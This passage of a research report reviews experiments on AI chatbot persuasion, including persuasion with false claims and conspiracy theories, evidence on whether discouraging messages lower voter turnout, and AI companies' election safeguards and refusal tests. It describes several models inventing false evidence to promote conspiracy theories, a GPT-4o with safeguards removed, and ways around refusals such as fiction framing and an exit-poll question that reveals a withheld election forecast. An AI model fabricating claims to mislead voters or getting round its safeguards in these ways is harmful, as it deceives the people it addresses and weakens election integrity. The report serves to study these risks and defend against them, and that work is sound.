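Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, though these are currently easier to scale up. Generating the text for one conversation costs very little, so most of the money presumably goes on finding people willing to have a long conversation.

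### Facts and falsehoods

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions to find out what makes a model persuasive. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the participant added only 0.4 points.

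The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the study, 81% of them were accurate, but the instruction to supply facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For GPT-4o's March 2025 version, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with the others. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

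Lying did not itself make the models more persuasive. Llama 3.1 405B was no more convincing when the researchers told it to make information up. A model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation may run out of good ones. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

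People were also bad at noticing the falsehoods. In the contest with expert persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied (0.05). People felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims just as often as from accurate ones.

The link between facts and persuasion doesn't hold for every model. Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to supply information and found that it didn't increase persuasion overall. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Opinions changed most in conversations where the model suggested practical steps, such as calling a representative, possibly because models make such suggestions to people who already seem to agree.

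The findings about facts are worrying for fraud accusations, because an operator can list any number of irregularities, some of them real, that seem to point to a stolen election. The findings matter less for a false notice that a polling place has moved, because the notice makes only one claim, and a reader with no reason to doubt it needs no further argument.

### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments measured only opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) also measured behaviour, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A model then tried to persuade them to sign it, in a conversation that averaged seven minutes. The control group talked to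 a model about a non-political topic, such as recycling.

A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and clicked to sign. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, six months later. Two of the four models in the second experiment were newer, but the instructions and two of the petitions also differed, so the larger effect doesn't show that models had become more persuasive.

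The models also affected how much people donated. In the first experiment, participants in the treatment group gave 4.9 pp more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 pp more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch the money to another charity. In the later contest with professional canvassers, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

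The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

These correlations are very uncertain because there are so few combinations to compare. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship could exist without being detected. Still, other results in the study suggest that opinions and actions respond to different things. Arguments full of facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting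 signatures (16.2 pp). Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques got the most signatures (23.7 pp), followed by asking people to plan when and how they would act (21.2 pp).

Conversations with the models changed opinions mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but they increased signing mostly among those who had.

If the same pattern holds for voting, a message would mainly deter people who were already half inclined to stay home. The model of the decision to vote implies the same. But nobody has tested whether the pattern holds when the aim is to stop people from acting.

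### Experiments with false beliefs

The petitions and policies were legitimate subjects for argument. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of false content. It reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Another AI system fact-checked the participants' theories and rated 91% of them false.

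The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Participants' average belief in the theory before the conversation was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, so its safeguards made little difference.

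The averages don't show that large changes were more common when the model argued against a theory. In that case, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Misleading arguments for a theory more often produced small changes that left people thinking there might be something to it.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told the models to promote a theory:

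| Model | Average change in belief | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief in it fell. Among the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims changed beliefs the most. This is consistent with Rand's remark, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

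Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its persuasive effect from 11.9 to 4.6 points. Sometimes the model began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory it was assigned to support. At other times it kept supporting the theory and misled people with true facts by leaving out the context that would have explained them. Fact-checkers can do little about such arguments, because every sentence may be correct.

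After the first experiment, the researchers told the participants who had heard arguments for a theory that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. This was close to an ideal correction, because it came immediately, dealt with each person's own theory and reached everyone who stayed to the end. Burkman and Wohl's victims, by contrast, waited two months before a judge ordered a correction.

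The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of participants willing to share a post in favour of their theory by 23.9 pp and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2 pp. Arguments in favour had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share willing to post in support by less than 9 pp, and neither increase was statistically significant.

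People who half believe a conspiracy theory may keep quiet about it because they could look foolish. That would limit how far a fraud accusation spreads. A rumour about immigration officers might spread more easily, because someone who doubts it can still pass it on as a precaution.

Like the APE results, these findings apply better to fraud accusations than to invented legal risks, which rely on fear of a personal loss. The participants also chose theories they already found somewhat plausible, whereas a voter may never have heard the false claim that debt collectors use mail-ballot records. Such a voter could be harder or easier to convince.

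### Experiments that asked about voting

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people intended to vote after a language model made claims that discourage voting. Several studies come close, but each lacks part of this design.

The *Nature* experiments measured voting intentions, but the chatbots argued about candidates. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* measured how likely people were to vote for a candidate who shared the view they had just heard, which concerns whom they would choose rather than whether they would vote.

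Two studies of chatbots that inform voters had mixed results. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which people who used a nonpartisan chatbot reported higher intentions to vote. In Macdonald's (2026) experiment, a chatbot that explained parties' positions improved participants' knowledge by about 13 percentage points but had little effect on their voting intentions. The first result suggests that a chatbot can affect people's plans to vote, but it doesn't show that a false message could lower those plans by a similar amount.

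Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 election to test whether AI-generated warnings could protect people against false election claims. They didn't use AI to spread the claims.

Ethics probably explains much of the gap. Researchers can correct a false belief about a moon landing at the end of a session with little risk. But if they frightened people about voting shortly before an election and the correction failed for a few, those people could miss their chance to vote. A safer experiment could use an imaginary election or recruit people after the polls had closed, but it would measure only what participants said they would do.

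### What carries over to claims that discourage voting

The biggest obstacle to applying these results is that participants were paid to talk with a model, at about £12 an hour in the petition study. An operator can't count on voters to give a chatbot that much attention, and the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. As an invented example, if an operator texts 100,000 people, 1% of them have a long conversation with a chatbot, and it stops one in ten of those from voting, 100 people stay home. A plain text message that 40% of recipients read would keep 200 people home, even if it lowered turnout among those readers by only half a percentage point.

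The actions in the experiments also took little effort. Signing a petition takes a minute or so, and many sympathetic people would do it if someone asked. Voting takes more effort, but most people who plan to vote have stronger reasons for it than for signing a petition they have just heard about. So a model that persuades 20 more people in 100 to sign a petition can't be expected to persuade 20 in 100 not to vote.

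Staying at home, however, takes no effort. A participant who liked a petition still had to open a website and type in their details, and some presumably gave up halfway. A voter who has become nervous about going to the polls can miss the election just by putting it off.

The effect also has to last until the election, and in most of the experiments researchers measured it within minutes. In the *Science* study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. A false claim sent in August will probably have lost much of its effect by November, but an operator can avoid this by waiting until just before the vote, as with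 the fake Biden call, which went out two days before.

The apparent source of a message also affects how persuasive it is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. An operator who poses as an election office or a civil rights group avoids being seen that way. We can learn little about such impersonation from the experiments on political issues, because the models in them had to persuade people by argument.

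Finally, the usual measures could miss the effect of an invented legal risk. In the earlier example, a voter stayed at home because she saw a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000. Her belief in the threat would be 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers who measured only average belief would conclude that the claim had failed, even though it had kept her from voting. For this type of claim, researchers would have to measure whether people vote, as in field experiments on turnout.

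## Whether discouraging messages lower turnout

A campaign to discourage voting works only if some people who would have voted do not. The evidence on whether this happens is strongest for ordinary political advertising and gets weaker the more closely the messages resemble false claims about voting.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

American states keep voter files, which record who voted in each election but not whom they chose. A researcher could send a false threat to a random half of a list of voters and later look up how many in each half had voted. But this would risk breaking the laws under which courts held Burkman, Wohl and Kramer liable. It would also be unethical. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) say in *Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout in the 2021 Georgia runoff election* that this is true of any experiment that could reduce real turnout and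 faith in elections.

The experiment would also have to be very large. If turnout is about 60%, researchers need roughly 154,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of half a percentage point (16 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.005²). If the threat had that effect, the experiment would keep about 770 people from voting.

Simulations can test messages without harming real voters. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) used a simulated social network of 20,000 AI agents to repeat a Facebook experiment with 61 million people, in which a single message on election day raised turnout. The agents responded in the same direction as people had, but the sizes of the effects differed, so a simulation like this can't reliably estimate how much threats affect turnout.

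The remaining option is to compare people who happened to see discouraging messages with people who didn't, but these groups usually differ in other ways. Suppose that 80% of keen voters and 40% of lukewarm ones turn out, and that an advertiser shows a discouraging ad to 700 lukewarm voters and 300 keen ones. Turnout in this group will be 52%. Among 300 lukewarm and 700 keen voters who don't see the ad, it will be 68%. The ad will seem to have cut turnout by 16 percentage points, even if everyone ignored it.

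### An advertising experiment with two million voters

In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It withheld the ads from a random group of voters to measure the ads' effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared 287,735 of these voters with 1,711,547 whom Acronym had tried to reach. All were between 18 and 55 and, according to Acronym's data, open to persuasion.

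The voters Facebook identified received an average of 754 ads each over eight months. Earlier field experiments had used much less advertising, and one pollster suggested it was too little to show an effect.

Even so, the campaign changed average turnout by only −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The fall among Trump leaners was no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant.

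These figures include people who never got the ads, because Facebook could match only about 60% of the intended audience to accounts. If the whole effect came from matched voters, turnout among matched Trump leaners fell by about 0.5 points (0.3 ÷ 0.6). Acronym spent $4.46 per matched voter, or roughly $900 for each Trump leaner who stayed home as a result.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide that election. Their experiment, which tested ads from Acronym, is the best causal evidence on whether a large digital campaign can lower turnout. Those ads were mostly news stories and videos about the candidates. They might have made a Trump supporter less enthusiastic, but they did not suggest that voting was dangerous or give the wrong election date.

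### Messages that encourage voting

Researchers have tried many times to raise turnout. According to *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026), these efforts usually raise it by zero to four percentage points, and no technique has consistently done better. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials in which online ads reached and engaged many people from under-registered groups but didn't increase registrations.

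*Don't Forget to Vote* (Dale and Strauss, 2009) tested text message reminders to registered voters before the 2006 American midterms, in an experiment with 8,053 people. The reminders raised turnout by 3 percentage points. Dale and Strauss argue that a noticeable reminder is enough to get people who already mean to vote to the polls.

A discouraging text doesn't necessarily lower turnout by the same 3 points, because a threat has to stop people from doing what they had planned, whereas a reminder helps them do it. A threatening text also reminds readers that there is an election, and some who don't believe the threat may become more likely to vote.

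### Advertisements that discouraged voting in 2016

The most direct evidence on discouraging messages comes from *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026). In the six weeks before the 2016 presidential election, volunteers ran software that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook, and the researchers then looked up whether they had voted. The sample of 10,441 people resembled the American voting-age population.

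Researchers identified 59,771 ads as voter suppression, in four categories: calls to boycott the election, deception, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate that target people on that candidate's own side. Only deception has to involve a falsehood, and none of the categories consists of legal threats. Much of the last two categories would count as ordinary politics if the sponsor were known.

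Kim and colleagues compared turnout among people who had seen these ads and people who hadn't, weighting the second group to match the first on 35 characteristics, including past voting. Turnout was 65.89% in the first group and 67.75% in the second, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. Among non-white people in mostly non-white counties of battleground states, whom the advertisers had targeted most, the gap was 17.3 points.

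There is good reason to doubt that the ads caused all of the gap. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared the group only with people who had seen other political ads, or only with people who had seen no political ads. Smaller comparison groups may partly explain this, but a robust effect should have remained significant in at least one of the comparisons.

The advertisers also chose whom to reach. Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio that they targeted "weaker links" in the Democratic Party, people who disliked its candidate or distrusted politics. Such people were already less likely to vote. The researchers adjusted for candidate preferences, and a check on 2012 turnout found no sign of this problem, but they couldn't adjust for all the data Facebook's targeting system had on its users.

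The 17.3-point gap is especially hard to believe as an effect of ads, because deliberate efforts rarely change turnout by more than four points. Some of the subgroup estimates are also imprecise. Kim and colleagues highlight in their media brief that turnout in the targeted group was 14.2 points lower than among its "counterparts", white people who hadn't seen the ads and lived in mostly white counties of other states. But white turnout was about 12 points higher than non-white turnout nationally, so most of that difference can be explained without the ads.

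The brief also equates the average gap with 4.7 million lost votes. That figure is 1.86% of about 250 million people, roughly the whole adult population, so it would be right only if every adult had seen the ads. If one in ten had seen them and the ads caused the entire gap, the loss would be about 470,000 votes.

The evidence on targeting is stronger. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* reports that non-white users in hotly contested states received four times as many of these ads as their white neighbours. This finding doesn't depend on whether the ads affected turnout.

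### Wrong polling places in Canada

The nearest evidence on procedural falsehoods comes from Canada's 2011 federal election. In the days before the vote, people in some electoral districts got automated calls that gave the wrong location for their polling station. Others complained of harassing calls supposedly from a candidate.

Cornwall and Kessler (2012), in *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?*, studied the 27 ridings where people had reported such calls by February 2012. They compared polling stations within each riding, on the theory that the calls had gone to opponents of the governing Conservatives. Turnout had fallen since 2008 at stations where most people opposed the Conservatives, and it had fallen further in the ridings with reported calls. Cornwall and Kessler estimated an average loss of about 3 percentage points in those ridings.

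The design is clever because it cancels out anything that affects a whole riding equally, such as the weather. But the evidence is correlational, and the list of ridings came from complaints, which may have been more common where the campaign was fierce. The estimated 3-point drop in turnout is also suspiciously large. If one in ten people who heard the call failed to vote because of it, the calls would have had to reach 30% of all eligible voters to cause that drop. Kessler said in Simon Fraser University's *Alleged robo-calling may have significantly impacted voting* (2012) that her results couldn't prove misconduct or call any riding's outcome into question.

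### Fraud accusations and the Georgia runoffs

On 5 January 2021, Georgia held two runoff elections that decided control of the US Senate. Trump had spent the previous two months claiming that Democrats had stolen the presidential election in Georgia and elsewhere. If such claims discourage the people who believe them from voting, they should have lowered Republican turnout in the runoffs.

Green and colleagues linked 45,431 Twitter accounts to Georgia's voter records. Their main analysis covered 7,324 people who were active on Twitter both before and after the presidential election. Of these, 558 had liked or shared posts promoting fraud claims, and 1,071 had liked or shared posts debunking them. The researchers measured how each person's participation changed between the two elections, adjusting for past voting, party and support for Trump's tweets.

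People who had promoted the claims were not significantly less likely to vote. However, the confidence interval runs from a 4.4-point fall in turnout to a 1.4-point rise, so the study can't rule out a fairly large drop. People who had debunked the claims were 2.4 points more likely to vote than expected. Anger at the accusations may have led them to vote, but people who rebut such claims probably already care more about elections.

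Fraga, Peskowitz and Szewczyk (2025), in *Can Elite Allegations of Election Fraud Demobilize Supporters?*, studied Trump's supporters in general, most of whom never posted about fraud. Their turnout fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to other people's. The decline was smaller in Georgia's 2022 Senate runoff, and the researchers call the effects "modest and short lived".

About 2.5 million Georgians had voted for Trump, and 1.7% of them is roughly 42,000 people. The Democrat won the closer of the two runoffs by about 55,000 votes, so an effect of this size would not have changed the result by itself, but it would have equaled about three-quarters of the margin.

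The accusations may not be the cause, though. Trump wasn't on the ballot in January, and some of his supporters may have been discouraged by his defeat or annoyed with the Republican candidates for not backing him firmly enough. Nearly everyone in Georgia had heard the accusations, so there was no unexposed group to compare them with.

The effect of fraud claims on trust is much better established than their effect on turnout. Berlinski and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, showed fraud claims to randomly chosen Americans after the 2018 midterms. The claims lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans, and corrections from mainstream sources didn't measurably restore it. There is no such experimental evidence that fraud claims affect turnout, only correlations. Many people vote in elections they distrust,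 sometimes because they think their side needs every vote it can get.

### Legal threats and identity theft

None of the studies above tested a threat of arrest, debt collection or identity theft, so they don't estimate how such threats affect turnout. The evidence from the Burkman and Wohl case is testimony. For example, the call led one plaintiff to vote in person instead of by mail, a harm that doesn't show up in turnout figures.

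Experiments with "social pressure" letters hint that threats could affect turnout more than attack ads do. Gelman and colleagues mention these messages as an exception to the usual limit of four points. The letters showed people whether they and their neighbours had voted in the past and warned that an updated list would follow. They raised turnout far more than ordinary appeals do. If the prospect of mild embarrassment can change whether people vote, the more serious threat of arrest could too. However, the letters' accurate personal records made the warning credible, and a recorded call about a secret police database includes no such proof.

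The call records from the robocall case could support a better study. Researchers could match the 85,307 numbers to voter files and compare those households' turnout and use of mail ballots with those of similar households in the same neighbourhoods that didn't get the call. The calls were not randomly assigned, but the study would not have to deceive anyone because the calls have already been made.

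### The argument that alarm is overblown

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have greatly overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. Prominent figures had predicted chaos in 2024, when nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections. The chaos didn't occur, and politicians' own lies mattered more than deepfakes.

Their explanation starts with how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. Campaigns and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, including $1.35 billion on ads with Google and Meta. Yet when Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments, their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow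 and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. According to *Don't Panic (Yet)*, this had no detectable effect on many outcomes, including turnout.

A Cato Institute brief on that experiment estimates that each dollar of presidential advertising gained at most 0.03 votes. At that rate, $150,000 would have gained at most 4,500 votes nationwide.

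AI also doesn't make false content cheaper to distribute, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are usually good at spotting false news and disbelieve true news more often than they believe false news.

The argument is convincing for national elections and for attempts to change people's choice of candidate. Simon and Altay wrote it before the experiments in which chatbots out-argued professional canvassers, but participants in those experiments were paid to pay attention, unlike voters. The argument is less convincing for claims that discourage voting, because most of the evidence concerns political preferences, which are hard to shift because people have held them for years. Few people have a long-held belief about where their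 polling station is. A threat can also deter people who don't believe it, since a small chance of a large loss can be enough.

Simon and Altay also worry that attention to AI distracts from more serious threats, such as voter disenfranchisement. AI use and disenfranchisement can overlap, because an operator can use a model to write the notice that keeps someone from voting. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* says AI has changed elections less than people expected, but lists last-minute attempts to deter voters among the harms possible even on a small scale.

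A discouraging message could decide a close election even if its effect on turnout were far too small to show up in national figures. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In 2017 a race for Virginia's House of Delegates ended in a tie, and officials drew the winner's name from a bowl.

Averages can also hide harm to a small community. If a rumour about immigration officers lowered turnout by 5 percentage points among naturalised citizens who make up 2% of an electorate, and had no effect on anyone else, average turnout would fall by 0.1 points. The standard error in the Acronym experiment was 0.12 points, so even a study of two million people would probably miss the effect unless the researchers knew which group to examine. Searching many groups for an effect risks a false positive, because a few will show large differences by chance. Researchers can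 reduce this risk by naming the groups in advance.

Finally, a voter who stays at home because of a lie has lost something whether or not the result changes.

### An estimate of votes not cast

A simple formula gives a sense of scale:

votes not cast = people targeted × share who read the message × fall in turnout among readers

If an operator texts 500,000 people, 20% read the message, and turnout among those readers falls by 0.5 percentage points, 500 fewer people vote. The next table changes one input at a time. All of these figures, including those in the table, are hypothetical.

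| Assumption | People targeted | Share who read it | Fall in turnout | Votes not cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500,000 | 20% | 0.5 pp | 500 |
| Shorter list | 50,000 | 20% | 0.5 pp | 50 |
| More readers | 500,000 | 60% | 0.5 pp | 1,500 |
| Weaker effect | 500,000 | 20% | 0.05 pp | 50 |
| Stronger effect | 500,000 | 20% | 3 pp | 3,000 |
| Backlash | 500,000 | 20% | −0.2 pp | 200 extra votes |

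The starting point is close to Florida's 537-vote margin, but the comparison overstates the operator's effect because some of the people who stay at home would have voted for the operator's side. If 80% of them favoured the opponent, 500 missing votes would change the margin by only 300 (400 − 100).

Text messages could not realistically produce larger margins on these assumptions. Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin by just under 23,000 votes in 2016. To produce that margin with the same 80–20 split, an operator would have to keep about 38,000 people at home, which would take 38 million text messages in a state of about 6 million people. If 60% of recipients read the text and turnout among those readers fell by 3 points, about 2.1 million messages would be enough. Those messages would still have to go to a large share of Wisconsin's voters, and a campaign of that size would be very hard to hide.

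The three inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result. The fall in turnout matters most because it has the widest range of plausible values. An operator knows how many people are on the list, and phone companies can see how many calls connect. For Burkman and Wohl's calls, there is a disputable figure of about half. There is no measured value for the effect of a false threat on its readers' turnout, which could even rise if enough of them get angry.

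The example assumes that one text message has an effect of 0.5 points, which is about the effect Acronym may have had by showing 754 ads to each Trump leaner it reached. That assumption is probably too high, unless fear works very differently from political argument. A false claim about voting procedure could have a much larger effect, because a reader who believes the wrong date and doesn't check it will almost certainly miss the vote.

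Even when discouraging messages work, a small campaign prevents few people from voting. Kramer paid for 9,581 calls before the New Hampshire primary. If half of them reached a listener and one listener in 20 stayed home as a result, the calls kept about 240 people from voting.

Only part of any such loss would be due to a language model, since a person could have written a single text for all 500,000 recipients. If tailoring each message with a model increased the fall in turnout from 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, the campaign would keep 600 people at home instead of 500, and the model would account for 100 of them.

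## Safeguards built and run by AI companies

AI companies can make their models harder to misuse for writing false claims about voting, though they can't stop people from writing such claims themselves. Most large companies use several safeguards at once because each one misses some cases.

### Usage policies

A usage policy is the set of rules that customers accept when they sign up. It doesn't block anything by itself, but it is useful because the company can train its models to follow the rules and close the accounts of people who break them.

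OpenAI has the most direct rule. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits election interference and "demobilization", OpenAI's word for discouraging people from taking part. Anthropic bans the use of Claude to spread misleading information about voting processes or to run deceptive political campaigns. Its Usage Policy also prohibits content that tries to suppress turnout through deception or intimidation. The ban on intimidation covers threats that the rule on misleading voting information doesn't, such as threats about old warrants or debts like the one in the Burkman and Wohl call, because these aren't really claims about the voting process.

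Google's clearest rules apply to what people publish on its platforms. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, writes that Google and YouTube prohibit content that misleads voters about how, when and where to vote. Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* lists voter suppression among the things YouTube bans. Google's rules for what people create with its AI tools are vaguer. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, noted in June that Google didn't discuss how it would stop people from making deceptive content with Gemini or its image and video generators. In September, Richardson announced extra protections against misleading election images but didn't describe them.

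Grok's developer, xAI, is now called SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, doesn't mention elections or voting, but it bans fabricating documents and evidence, deceptively impersonating real people and creating fake accounts. The company could therefore close the account of someone who forged a government memo. However, the ban on fabricating evidence achieves little if Grok will fabricate it on request, as it did in the Brennan Center's tests.

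According to Bernard, Meta's 2026 election statement has no information about safeguards for its chatbot or its open-weight Llama models. Llama's policy prohibits creating or promoting disinformation. Mistral, which also develops open-weight models, has rules specifically about elections, as does ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice in the fake Biden call.

OpenAI also restricts honest campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaign messages at scale, including texts, robocalls and messages for particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one. OpenAI can enforce this rule without working out whether a message is true, but the rule covers only messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A text with the wrong election date takes no side, so OpenAI would have to treat it as interference or demobilisation, which requires someone to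 recognise that the date is wrong.

Anthropic prohibited all political campaigning with its tools in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), but by 2026 it treated creating campaign content as a legitimate request in its tests.

### What refusal scores measure

In April 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 600 election prompts that resembled how people talk to Claude. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate. An appropriate response meant declining a harmful request or helping with a legitimate one, so a model that refused everything would score 50%. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, making about one mistake.

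Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which a user works towards an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these conversations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. In its system cards, Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if the model behaves well throughout, according to criteria written for that type of risk.

A model can respond appropriately without refusing outright. When a user asked for a novel scene involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, because the script would have worked just as well outside the novel. Opus 5 declined to write reactions to a debate in the voices of made-up people because the reactions could serve as templates for fake grassroots posts. Most of the models in the DisElect test readily wrote similar material.

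In July, Anthropic added a set of conversations specifically about elections. It has 12 scenarios, such as packaging fabricated election claims as viral content and writing code to help clone an elected official's voice. Each scenario runs ten times with different simulated users, which makes 120 conversations. The scores that Anthropic published in September, for models without a system prompt, were:

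| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Legitimate requests refused | Conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% | 91% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 0.17% | 91% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 99.67% | 0% | 90% |

The margins of error in the last column are 4 to 6 percentage points, so the models do not clearly differ. All of them are older than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, six days after the midterms.

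The near-perfect scores on single requests are less precise than they look. Fable 5 scored 99.33% in July and 100% in September on the same benchmark, a difference of two requests out of 300. A model that failed on 1% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 300 correctly (0.99³⁰⁰).

The conversations are a better guide to what a determined operator could get from the models, which fail in about one in ten of them. Anthropic's reviewers describe some typical failures across all kinds of harmful request. Opus 5 was more willing to produce harmful content when the user presented it as fiction or a mock-up. Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes helped with something it had already refused. Once, Opus 5 explained its refusal to help with coordinated posting in so much detail that the user could have learned how platforms detect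 such posting.

### When a developer grades its own model

Anthropic has an interest in good results, and it wrote the scenarios, set the criteria and ran the tests. Another Claude model plays the user in the conversations. If the two models have similar blind spots, the simulated user may never try an approach that a person would think of.

Outsiders' results have been less reassuring. Stokel-Walker got around Opus 4.6's refusals, and Kowal and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 rarely refused to argue for conspiracy theories. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's because the outsiders used different requests and judged for themselves what a model should refuse. A score of 100% means that the model declined 300 specific requests that Anthropic considers harmful.

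The tests may also understate Claude's safety in practice, because Anthropic ran them without the monitoring it uses on real conversations. Anthropic does publish its failures, while the 2026 election statements from OpenAI and Google contain no refusal scores, so voters and researchers can't compare the three companies on this measure.

An accurate score can go out of date because a model's behaviour can change. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. The models' behaviour drifted gradually and sometimes changed abruptly. Some of the abrupt changes did not coincide with any announced update.

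Cen and colleagues also found a way around one type of refusal. Many models wouldn't predict who would win the election, but they would predict how different groups of voters would answer exit-poll questions. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 42% of both groups combined will choose a certain answer. If h is the share of Harris voters, then 60h + 20(1 − h) = 42, so h is 55% and the model has in effect predicted a Harris win. These forecasts changed from one question to the next, so they were useless as predictions. But the method shows a general weakness of refusal training, which is that a model may refuse a question and still answer others that together reveal its answer.

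### System prompts

A company can supplement its model's training with instructions in the system prompt. In the September tests, the Claude app's system prompt raised Fable 5.1's share of harmless responses from 94.67% to 99.53% across 16 types of harmful request. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, it raised the share of appropriate responses from 60% to 94%.

The prompt made no measurable difference in the election conversations, where the score was 88% with it and 90% without it. It helped much more in the self-harm conversations, which may be because Anthropic had added instructions about self-harm to the prompt shortly before the release.

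Someone who wants to generate a million text messages would probably avoid the app, because typing requests by hand is slow and programmers who pay for direct access to the model write their own system prompts.

### Classifiers and the problem of rare events

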